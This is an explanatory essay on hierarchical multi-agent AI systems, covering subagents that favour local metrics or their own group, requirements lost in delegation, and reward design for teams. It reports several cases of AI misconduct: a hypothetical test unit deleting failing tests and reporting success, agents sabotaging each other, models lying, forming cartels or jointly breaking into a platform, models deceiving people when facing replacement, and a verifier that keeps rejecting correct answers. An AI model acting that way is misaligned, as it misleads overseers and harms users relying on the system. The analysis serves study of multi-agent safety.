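# Subagents that serve narrow interests in hierarchical AI systems

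## Subagents, ownership and narrow constituencies

In a hierarchical AI system, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. In current systems, all of these agents are usually large language models with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The orchestrator often creates subagents during the task, and *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, includes this in its definition of an agent swarm. Delegation to subagents is common. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, lists the widely used programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support it.

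Dividing the work among agents saves time and means that no single model has to keep track of a very long task. For these reasons, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such systems would spread and that developers would replace hand-written roles with models trained to coordinate. Some of this has happened. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 subagents. Its successor, K2.6, directs up to 300.

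A subagent can come to put its own score, its teammates or one user ahead of the overall task. Checking each agent by itself will not reliably reveal this, because groups behave differently from their members. Anthropic, for example, found that teams of agents reach more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent does.

### A ticket site and its three units

Suppose a theatre wants a website that sells tickets. An orchestrator reads the request and sets up three units. Each unit is a subagent, or a team of subagents, that owns one part of the task. The frontend unit builds the pages customers see, the backend unit writes the program that tracks seats and takes payments, and the test unit checks the code. All three write to a shared workspace, in this case a code repository, and can message each other over a common channel.

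Real products look much like this. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of Claude Code, describes a team lead, teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox. Among other uses, it suggests the feature for changes that span "frontend, backend, and tests, each owned by a different teammate".

Ownership is the right to make decisions about part of the task without asking first. The backend unit, for instance, may choose a database. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how the company Cursor had thousands of agents write a web browser, and it helps explain why builders grant this right. In an early version, all agents had equal roles and coordinated through one shared file. Twenty agents achieved about as much as one to three would have, with all of them avoiding the hard parts in favor of small, safe changes. In the final design,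 a root planner owns the user's whole request, and subplanners fully own a "narrow slice" of it. Workers below them carry out single tasks, unaware of the larger system.

Ownership solved a real problem, but it came with a restricted view. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), subagents under a central orchestrator generally cannot see the full task.

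### How every local score can rise while the result gets worse

The system objective, G, measures the success of the whole system. For the ticket site, let G be the number of customers who get a valid ticket out of every hundred who try to book, and let it start at 90. Each unit i also has a local objective, g_i, which is the measure of success it has been given or has learned to pursue. Now suppose each unit makes one change that improves its own measure.

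| Unit | Local objective g_i | Change | g_i before and after | Effect on G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontend | Share of pages that load within a second | Drops the checks on the order form | 80% → 95% | −6 |
| Backend | Share of requests answered within a tenth of a second | Reads free seats from a list that is up to a minute old | 85% → 98% | −8 |
| Test | Share of tests that pass | Deletes the tests that span frontend and backend | 92% → 100% | −5 |

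All three units now report progress, but G has fallen from 90 to 71. The figures are invented, and simple addition understates the loss, because in practice the missing tests would also have caught some of the other faults. Most improvements to g_i help G, which is why people use local measures. The problem is changes like these, which do harm that the measure of the unit making them doesn't capture.

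A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. In a language model, the trained weights and the input text together determine the policy. A reward is a number that scores behaviour during training, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. A deployed subagent usually receives no reward, but it has a g_i because earlier training shaped it or because its instructions state one. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by its own measure by changing only its own policy. The three changes in the table form an equilibrium. If the backend unit went back to live seat data, eight more customers would get their tickets, but the unit's own score would drop by 13 points, so g_i gives it no reason to switch back.

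Cursor's engineers encountered the pattern in a later project, in which agents rebuilt the database program SQLite. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that some files grew enormous because each agent added only a little code and no agent was responsible for keeping the files small. In one run, 1,173 agents touched the worst of these files, which accumulated 7,771 conflicts (clashing edits). Cursor then redesigned the system, in part by letting workers flag oversized files for an outside agent to split, and the most contested file had 47 conflicts. Cursor also made many other changes between the two runs, so the drop cannot be attributed to the new file rule alone.

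### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

The theatre faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests may differ from its own and who has information that the principal lacks. The agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it got. In the example, this loss is 19 tickets per hundred attempts.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply this framework to language models. They define a delegated multi-agent system as a principal agent and a set of subagents. The principal chooses how to divide the task and assigns each subtask to a subagent, which produces an output from its local context and any task-specific information it obtains. The principal then combines the outputs into a single outcome, for example by a vote.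 It sees the outputs but not the work behind them, which stays in each subagent's own context window, the text a model can take into account. The definition does not include direct contact among subagents. The ticket team has such contact, through its repository and its channel, and a coalition could hardly form without some.

Hidden action, or moral hazard, concerns what an agent does after it accepts a task. For example, the test unit might delete tests that fail and report that everything passes. Hidden information, or adverse selection, concerns what an agent knows about itself beforehand. The backend unit might be poor at payment code but accept the assignment anyway, and the orchestrator gives it the job because it can't tell a strong unit from a weak one. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear for language models, because nobody has settled what counts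 as entering a contract with one.

Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A miner can work hard or shirk, and the owner sees only the find, which is worth $2,000 if it is good and $500 if it is bad. The chance of a good find is two-thirds if the miner works hard and one-third if he shirks. Under a fixed wage, the miner shirks whatever the amount, so the owner pays nothing and expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good find, the miner earns about $33 more on average by working hard, and will do so if that outweighs the effort. The owner's expected profit then rises to about $1,433, without any supervision.

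It is unclear how much of this applies when the miner is a language model, which has no wage to spend and doesn't get tired. Rauba and colleagues argue that the economist's assumption of a utility-maximiser may suit these models better than it suits people, because developers train them to optimise objectives. They also argue that subagents can develop goals of their own, and cite simulations in which models deceived people or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The simulations show that such behaviour is possible, but they are little evidence of how often an ordinary coding subagent has private aims. The ticket team's problems arise even though its subagents have no such aims.

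### Where a constituency comes from

A unit's constituency is whoever or whatever its behaviour in fact favours, such as its members, its own metric or a single user. Because the definition concerns behaviour, a unit can have a constituency without loyalty or self-interest in any human sense. Observers can identify the constituency by checking who gains when interests diverge.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (the software around the model that supplies tools and instructions) and their model. If two agents run on the same model but serve different ends, the difference must therefore come from what they have been told, what they have seen or what they can do.

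The most obvious source of a subagent's narrow interests is its prompt. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program. Their orders differed only in which programming language to use, but the copies began to sabotage one another.

Training works more slowly and is harder to see. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents, and that this helped lead its agents to break into the AI platform Hugging Face together. If developers instead reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a group result, Anderson predicts that agents will claim credit and hide their work from one another. The evidence on competitive settings is firmer. In a simulated business contest, Claude models lied and formed cartels, which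 Anthropic attributed to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

Agents can be influenced as much by what they have seen others do as by their orders. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points among a member of its own group, a member of the other group and itself. The group name alone led agents to give their own side about 2 points more than the other. The history of play added another 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models in the study. Three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split evenly in live play. When Chen replaced the real history with a script in which each group favoured its own members,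 Astra favoured its group by 5.6 points and Sonnet by 5.7, while Opus stayed below 1.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that group labels alone can split agents into blocs. They gave groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from several families of open-weight models, joint tasks such as electing a leader. Every agent had the same goal, and none gained by siding with its own model family. Once agents could see one another's model family, they formed blocs along family lines, and the success rate in the cooperative games fell from 96% to 81%. The blocs followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them or replaced them with colours.

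This seems to contradict Chen's weak label effect, but the difference is probably that Chen's agents had to give up their own points to favour anyone. In a version where they gave up nothing, the bare label was worth about 6 points on the typical model that responded to it. Agents also give up nothing when they vote for a leader. The elections ran over many rounds as well, so an early tilt towards one's own label could grow into a history of the kind Chen describes.

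The last source is the user. According to Anthropic's manual for agent teams, a person can message any teammate directly, bypassing the lead. If the theatre's marketing manager asks the frontend unit for a large animated banner, the unit can fully satisfy the manager while the banner slows the pages and drives customers away, and the orchestrator may never learn why they left.

### Three symptoms and their rival explanations

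Narrow constituencies matter here because of three symptoms. Local optimization is the pattern in the first table: a unit improves its own result at the system's expense. In a closed coalition, some agents coordinate for their joint benefit and keep others out of their dealings. Resistance to new participants means that existing members ignore, underuse or refuse an agent that joins later. For each of these, an observer might suspect that the units want different things. They may also simply be bad at working together, or be doing exactly what someone told them to do. On the ticket team the possibilities look like this:

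| Symptom | Divergent incentives | Lack of ability to coordinate | Obedience to a narrow instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local optimization | The test unit scores higher after deleting failing tests | Two units edit one file, and one overwrites the other's work | The prompt demands fast pages and omits valid orders |
| Closed coalition | Frontend and backend share a bonus that a third member would dilute | The pair avoids the test unit because every three-way change ends in a clash | The prompt tells the backend unit to take requests from the frontend unit only |
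| Resistance to new participants | A new payments unit would take over work that counts towards the backend unit's score | The newcomer does not know the team's conventions | The newcomer is missing from the list of approved contributors |

Different explanations in the same row will often produce the same log of finished work. Changing the reward, the means of coordination or the wording of the order, one at a time, can separate them. Cursor's two projects contain rough versions of the last two tests. When workers on the SQLite project collided on a file, they either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. Lin attributes both responses to workers being bad at merging, though the first can look selfish and the second timid. Cursor added a neutral agent to resolve conflicts for all parties. On the browser project, agents paid too little attention to speed until they were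 given explicit instructions and enforced time limits, and they pulled in outside code libraries until a later order listed the forbidden ones. Lin blames the instructions, observing that a list of specific things to do implicitly lowers the priority of everything missing from it.

Closed groups are easy to misread in the same way. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a computer game in a shared repository. Agents running on older models edited the same files and produced conflicting changes that they then abandoned. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but Anthropic found that they did so by hardly collaborating, with each agent keeping largely to its own files. Limited skill at collaborating explains this at least as well as territorial behavior does, since Claude Sonnet 5 managed both to share files and to merge its changes. The blocs that Del Giudice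 and colleagues observed are further evidence against reading a motive into every faction, because the agents were neither rewarded for splitting nor told to split.

The evidence on newcomers is less clear. Chen found that agents running on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave an established member about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. The newcomer had no record of generosity, and agents had to give something up to award points, so the gap could as easily reflect reasonable caution towards a stranger as a defence of the group's advantages.

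## How splitting a task drops the goals no one was assigned

On the ticket site, each unit raised its own score by giving up something the rest of the system needed. A system can also lose part of its goal earlier, when the orchestrator writes the units' orders.

### From one request to three orders

Suppose the theatre's request includes a rule that no customer may pay for a seat that someone else already holds. The orchestrator turns the request into three subtask specifications, which tell each unit what to deliver. The frontend unit must build an order form, the backend unit must write one function that charges a card and another that reserves a seat, and the test unit must test every function. The orchestrator leaves the rule about seats out of all three specifications, perhaps because it doesn't belong to any one part. The frontend unit then writes a form that charges the card before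 reserving the seat. Both functions work and every test passes, but when two people click on the same seat within the same second, one of them is charged without getting a seat.

Each unit has followed its instructions fully, so the orchestrator receives three truthful reports of success and combines the results. The tests can't reveal the fault because the test unit wrote them from instructions with the same omission.

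Some requirements concern a single unit, such as a rule that the order form must work with a screen reader. The orchestrator can protect these by copying them into that unit's instructions. The rule about seats is harder to protect because it governs the order of two steps. Even if all three units had received it, each could have assumed another was handling it.

Each level of delegation adds another chance to lose a requirement. In Cursor's browser project, a request passed from a root planner to a subplanner and then to a worker. Suppose a request contains ten requirements, each with a 95% chance of surviving each of those two handoffs. All ten would reach the workers in about 36% of cases (0.95 to the power of 20). This calculation assumes that omissions are independent, but real ones are not, because an orchestrator that omits one privacy rule will probably omit the next.

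James March and Herbert Simon described how this happens in human organizations in *Organizations* (1958). A large organization can't act directly on a broad goal, so it breaks the goal into subgoals and gives each department one. Members of a department then tend to judge actions by their subgoal alone, even where it conflicts with the goal of the whole organization. March and Simon named three things that strengthen this tendency. People notice and remember what fits their subgoal, they talk mostly to colleagues who share it, and the division of labour determines which information reaches them.

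The point about information applies almost unchanged to language models, since a subagent's only information about the task is what its context window holds. It is less certain whether models also have selective attention. March and Simon also distinguished operational goals, which people can use to test an action, from goals that provide no such test. This distinction helps predict which requirements will be lost. An orchestrator can easily pass on "pages load within a second", but it would have difficulty turning "treat customers fairly" into an instruction for a database subagent.

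### Twelve tasks, done alone and in teams

Anthropic's finding that teams are more effective but less ethical comes from a fairly direct test of this mechanism. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams whose members had different roles and a common goal. In the main comparison, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, so any difference had to come from how the agents worked.

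For ten of the tasks, the agents formed a consultancy. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote a proposal for a client. Each scenario tempted the agents to recommend conduct for which a US federal agency had punished real companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities that refinance their loans or pay late fees. (Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle a discriminatory lending case.) The single agent received the same list of roles and had to simulate the firm's deliberations by itself.

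Seven language models from different providers graded the proposals from 1 to 7. They judged business value by criteria from consulting competitions, such as cost savings and a fast timeline, and ethics by eight criteria adapted from the constitution, Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

The other two tasks were software projects. A project manager split the job into tickets, and coders wrote the parts and approved one another's work. One project was a news recommender, and the other was a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Articles with misinformation drew more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the business goal and the ethical goal always conflicted. The researchers ran the finished programs on new data and counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases,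 so they needed no graders.

Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times, and converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. In the consultancy, teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a shorter account of the work by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, gives the figures for the loan scenario. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial-health programmes, scoring 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and keeping them refinancing, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

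Refusals account for about a fifth of the ethics gap between single agents and teams. Single agents refuse more often, and a refusal gets nearly full marks for ethics. On the scale from 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points overall and by 2.27 after the researchers excluded every refusal.

The model graders may also have contributed to the gap, for instance by rewarding cautious wording. Shen and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them, and told them to judge what each proposal would do if a company carried it out, regardless of its tone. The crowdworkers gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the model graders. Human and model scores correlated only moderately, at 0.57, and only one person rated each proposal, so the check is better evidence for the direction of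 the gap than for its size.

### How a team came to promote the articles it was meant to avoid

The news task shows the mechanism most clearly. The written brief set targets of at least 5 million views and less than 5% misinformation in the top 50 articles. In one run, a single agent designed a formula that cut scores by up to 70% for articles likely to contain misinformation. Its list contained 20% misinformation and drew 2.7 million views.

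In the matching team run, one coder wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, although it gave the limit as 20%. Another coder wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores at the top. The team's list contained 88% misinformation and drew 4.1 million views. According to Shen and colleagues, neither coder could catch the contradiction because neither could see the other's work.

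The code would have made sense in a queue for human moderators, who want to see the most suspicious articles first. The second coder may have misunderstood what its part was for, which is easy to do when working on a fragment of a project. Design choices differed across the other runs too. The single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capitals, in 30 of 50 runs, while the teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

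The software tasks are also better evidence on lost goals, because their written briefs included the ethical limit. In the loan scenario, the bank asked for profitable targeting, and the objection to it came from Claude's training. The team dropped a constraint that Anthropic wanted, and the bank might well say that the team served it faithfully and the single agent didn't. The ethics gap was much smaller in the software tasks than in the loan scenario, at 0.14 for news and 0.15 for sepsis. Each task has its own scale, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that writing a constraint into the brief helps but isn't enough.

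### What happened to the agents that objected

The consultancy agents with broad roles saw the ethical problem and raised it by email. Those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, carried on without considering it. They ignored the emails, then stopped including the objectors in their own.

The agents may have left out a colleague because an agent with a financial projection to finish has little use for messages about discrimination, and so writes to those who help it finish. This is a simpler explanation than a closed coalition, which is what the pattern looks like from outside. Economic theories of exclusion assume that those who exclude others gain a larger share of something, but these agents all had the same goal and gained no such share. Shen and colleagues found the pattern by reading transcripts and don't report how often it occurred.

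Even when an objection reached the final proposal, its meaning could change. Agents' concerns about the loan plan became a "compliance documentation framework", a set of records the bank could use to defend itself against regulators. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to training for helpfulness. Agents tended to accommodate a colleague's unethical suggestion by adding caveats, whereas a single agent would have dropped the idea.

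In the software teams, reviewers who might have caught such problems mostly ran the existing tests and approved the ticket. In one run, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the owner of the ranking engine to approve it. The owner had already written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suspect that a reviewer's presence can do harm, because each agent then assumes that another is responsible for ethics.

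Rearranging the team made little difference either. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, varying the mix of roles and who could email whom. Some were hierarchies, some had a central hub, some were flat and some were random. Hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered more. Firms with a larger share scored higher on business and lower on ethics. In the firms with the best combinations of the two scores, either all the agents had such prompts or none did. Adding a few agents with these prompts to a firm that had none lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain in business.

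These structures differed in who talked to whom. None of them, as described, gave an agent the job of tracking the ethical goal for the whole system, so the result doesn't rule out that such a role would help. Shen and colleagues didn't test this kind of remedy, but they suggest monitor agents as one to study in future work.

### Newer models close the gap on some tasks

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested for safety in agentic work. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

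| Setting | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With the upgraded model, the gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. Single agents scored about the same with either model, so the upgrade mainly changed the teams' scores. The teams also lost their business advantage, as one would expect when the profit comes from breaking the rule. Some teams still had very low ethics scores in two consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and the other about election sentiment.

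The news recommender was an exception. Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by about 0.21, so the gap between them stayed the same. A developer who tested only single agents would have seen the improvement but missed the gap.

Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's. The gap was largely absent in the two OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues tested, but neither result is very reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send a correctly formatted email and did worse at business than a single agent. Since OpenAI didn't train these models on Claude's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's own published rules for its models. Under those rules, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, including the loan scenario, where the difference was 1.4 points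 out of 7.

All these models date from 2025 and are several generations older than the Claude Opus 5.5 in Chen's experiments, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to current teams. But the experiment does show that agents that behave well alone can behave worse as a team, and that a better model doesn't always fix this.

### Goal drift in agents with fixed roles

A unit can also lose sight of the overall goal even when its order was sound. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group in Singapore and China, borrows March and Simon's picture of work as a series of temporary subgoals that serve one overall goal. It defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall one. A single agent can drift too. In the paper's example, a search agent finds the actress it needs to answer a question, then runs three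 more searches on the same film.

In a team, agents drift toward the goals of their assigned roles. Shen, Gong and colleagues describe a verifier, an agent that checks answers before the team submits them, which keeps rejecting correct answers. Its role is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt, and it prioritizes that standard over finishing the task. Each rejection sends the searchers back to work, so a run that had already succeeded can end in failure.

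Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 60% of correct answers and the system allows three attempts. Even if the searchers submit a correct answer every time, about 22% of tasks will fail (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The verifier may still look excellent when judged only by the answers it accepts, because nearly all of them are right.

Adding a supervisor that knows the overall goal may not solve this problem. Shen, Gong and colleagues built a steering agent that reads the goal and the state of the work and decides whether to step in. Without special training, it made a team of five roles perform worse. The agent also had to judge when an interruption would help, and knowing the goal was evidently not enough for that.

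The researchers then trained the steering agent by reinforcement learning. They took moments from earlier runs, had it try several interventions at each, and let the unchanged workers finish the task every time. An intervention earned a reward if it led to better final results than the other attempts and runs without intervention, so the reward depended on the success of the whole task. After training, the steering agent raised the team's performance by 5.34 points. With single agents, it raised performance by 1.84 points before training and by 6.66 points after, and the trained version intervened less than once per task on average.

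Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a small experiment in which drift spread from role to role. Five agents ran a simulated service company, with responsibility for operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk. After an outage at an important customer, the company had to decide whether it owed the customer credit under its service contract. The finance agent mentioned the timing of a release in its note but left out the decision to hold back an approval, which was part of the cause. The engineering agent worked from that note and dropped the decision entirely. The operations agent then updated the work order from engineering's version.

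By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause of the outage. The billing system showed a stopped clock, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger a credit and a review. All five agents had received decisive evidence in round five, but they wrote five more reports without changing anything. A single agent given the same scenario with the same random seeds didn't drift.

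This evidence is thin, because the post doesn't give the number of runs and the author settled on this scenario after several others had failed to produce any drift. In the failed designs, when every role could see the same lasting memo, the agents behaved like a group editing one note, and the records stayed accurate. That fits the idea that a restricted view starts the drift, but it doesn't explain why the agents kept to their story once they all had the evidence. Strange Loop Canon suggests that they may have preferred their own earlier accounts and been unwilling to go beyond their job descriptions.

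### Whether only the top agent matters

If lost goals begin with the orchestrator's orders, making the orchestrator trustworthy might seem sufficient. A reader of Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* raised this objection, asking if the key question isn't still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical theory of agents that consist of other agents, as corporations consist of departments. Kulveit counts a group as an agent in its own right if people can usefully predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. The theory would describe the group and its members with the same kind of mathematical object, and would let them hold different beliefs and have goals concerning each other, as when a company wants loyal employees. Kulveit thinks existing theories don't offer this.

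Kulveit answered that the larger agent doesn't have to be the more powerful one. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has some agency but not much power over its members. This clarifies what he means by a hierarchy, but it doesn't answer the practical question, because an orchestrator does have power over its subagents.

A reviewer of the post offered a toy model that shows why a group's goals are separate from its members' goals. Two players each put down a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Each may choose heads or tails, or flip the coin. A player who expects the opponent to exploit any fixed choice does best by flipping, so an observer can ascribe a goal to each player. The pair can also be treated as one agent that chooses both moves. Two flips produce the four possible outcomes equally often, and the average value of those outcomes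 can't exceed the value of the best one, so the pair could always do at least as well by picking the best outcome directly. No goal therefore makes flipping the pair's uniquely best choice, and the observer has no grounds for ascribing a goal to the pair, even though each player appears to have one.

Experiments by Shen and colleagues address the objection more directly. The model they used as a software manager usually built safeguards into the news recommender when it worked alone, but when it managed a team, the product mostly lacked them. An orchestrator that would act well alone is therefore not enough to ensure that its team does.

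The objection still has some force, because a better manager might put the limit on misinformation into every ticket it writes. Shen and colleagues replaced the model in all positions at once, so we can't tell from their results whether better managers or better workers closed the gap for Opus 4.5. Upgrading only the manager in one test and only the workers in another would show which.

### Whether these are failures of competence

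Another objection is that the agents are just not very good at their jobs yet. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals with some skill. Many of the failures it covers are incompetent ones.

The largest set of evidence on this comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Few of the failures look like rivalry between agents. Agents withheld information from another agent in less than 1% of the failures and ignored another agent's input in 1.9%. More often, they disobeyed the task specification (11.8%) or strayed from the task (7.4%).

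A later application of the same 14 types also favours the competence view. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of language models that carry out diagnostic investigations, compared three models and found the fewest failures in Gemini 3 Flash, which also diagnosed most accurately.

Yet Cemri and colleagues also redesigned a team in two ways while keeping the same model, and its success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with one redesign and 15.6 with the other. Better models would presumably have helped too, but part of the problem was the team's organization.

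Shen and colleagues' results are harder to explain by clumsiness alone, because their Opus 4.1 teams beat single agents on the business goal. The teams' higher score is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, since misinformation draws views and a team that promoted it by mistake would also score well. The GPT-5-mini teams are a better comparison because they were clumsy, and they lost business value without showing the same trade of ethics for profit.

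A coder that builds exactly what its ticket describes is neither incompetent nor disloyal. But a more capable coder might guess that a rule is missing and ask about it, so better models could shrink the problem even where lack of skill didn't cause it. Two of the three gaps nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, which is consistent with this, but the third persisted, which is a reason not to count on better models to fix the problem.

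Counting errors also requires agreement about whose task it is. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different principals and keep private information, and compares them with the failure types identified by Cemri and colleagues. In this setting, the same act can be faithful service to one principal and a failure for another. When the frontend unit installs the marketing manager's banner and this slows down the ticket site, the manager will record a success, while the theatre will record a fault.

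## What local, shared and marginal rewards teach a subagent

The frontend unit would learn to install more banners if developers trained it on the marketing manager's record, and to leave them out if they used the theatre's. A badly chosen reward changes the agent's policy and therefore its behaviour in later tasks, whereas a badly written order affects one task.

Developers can choose among three basic kinds of reward. A local reward gives agent i its own measure, g_i. A shared reward gives every agent G, the result of the whole system. A difference reward gives agent i the marginal effect of its own choice:

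D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i at its default action)

Here z stands for the actions of all the agents, and the default action is a fixed action, such as doing nothing, that replaces whatever agent i did. If the system scored 90 and would have scored 84 had agent i taken the default action, agent i receives a reward of 6.

### Ten agents and one server

Suppose ten agents have one job each. An agent can run its job on its own machine, where the job is worth 2, or on a shared server. The server is faster but slows down as more agents use it, so with x users each job there is worth 10 − x. The total for all ten agents is

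G = x(10 − x) + 2(10 − x) = 36 − (x − 4)²

which is highest, at 36, when four agents use the server.

Under local rewards, each agent receives the value of its own job, so agents keep joining the server as long as a job there is worth more than the 2 it would be worth on their own machines. The seventh user gets 3, but an eighth would get only 2, so it has no reason to join. With seven users, the ten agents earn a total of 27. If the eighth joined anyway, the total would drop to 20, the same as if the server didn't exist. The seventh user gains 1 by joining but lowers the reward of each of the other six by 1, and its own reward doesn't include that loss.

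For the difference reward, the default action here is to run the job locally. An agent on the server then receives G with x users minus G with x − 1 users, or 9 − 2x. The fourth user receives 1, because it gains 4 by joining and reduces three others' gains by 1 each. A fifth would receive −1, because it would gain 3 and reduce four others' gains by 1 each. An agent that stays on its own machine receives 0. The agents therefore stop at four users and reach the best total.

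A shared reward leads to the same outcome. With four users, any agent that switches lowers the total from 36 to 35, which also lowers its own reward. The subtraction in D_i seems to add work here without changing the outcome.

### Whether an agent can see its own effect

The subtraction is there because agents have to learn from the reward by trial and error. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied this problem for large groups of learning programs, and *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes two properties they wanted a reward to have. A reward is factored if the whole system benefits whenever an agent's own reward rises. It is learnable if a learning algorithm can easily find out how to raise it.

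The test for whether a reward is factored is to change only agent i's action while everyone else's stay fixed. The local reward fails this test, as the example of the seventh user shows. The shared reward passes trivially. The difference reward passes because its subtracted term replaces agent i's action with the default. That term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any change in the agent's action changes D_i and G by the same amount. According to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, the same is true of any reward that equals G minus a term that doesn't depend on agent i's action.

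*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* treats learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the effect of an agent's own action on its reward, and the noise is the effect of all other agents' actions on that reward.

With ten agents the noise is modest, but suppose a company runs a hundred such groups, each with its own server, and G adds up all their results. Early in training, every agent chooses between the server and its own machine at random, with equal odds. On average, 4.5 of an agent's nine groupmates are on the server, which is slightly too many, so joining them lowers G by 2 on average. The other agents' random choices make G vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 46. The agent would have to try each option about a thousand times before the error in its averages shrank to the size of the effect.

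The difference reward removes the results of the other 99 groups, because they are the same in both terms. The remaining variation is about 3 and comes from the nine agents that share the server, so by the same standard two or three tries are enough.

| Reward | Average effect on the agent's reward of choosing the server | Random variation | Users per server once agents have learned | Total per group |
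| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | +2.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 27 |
| Shared | −2 | 46 | 4 | 36 |
| Difference | −2 | 3 | 4 | 36 |

The local reward is the easiest to learn from, but it teaches a subagent to pursue its own narrow goal instead of the system's. Some noise remains in the difference reward. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that this is hard to avoid because, in general, a group can't have rewards that are both factored and free of noise for every agent.

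Wolpert and Tumer called their version of the difference reward the "wonderful life" utility, a name that recalls the film where a man sees his town as it would have been without him. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, which applies the idea to tiny electronic components, points out that fixed defaults other than the agent's absence keep the same advantages. Another variant, the "aristocrat" utility, subtracts the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken. It is usually easier to learn from but harder to compute.

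### Choosing a default for the ticket site

The three changes to the ticket site show why the default matters. If the default is to leave a unit's part as it was, the frontend, backend and test units receive −6, −8 and −5 for their changes, although each change raised the unit's own measure.

Suppose the default is to deliver nothing. If either the pages or the payment program is missing, the site sells no tickets, so the subtracted term is zero for both the frontend and the backend unit, and each receives all of G. For units the system can't do without, this default makes the difference reward the same as a shared reward, and equally noisy.

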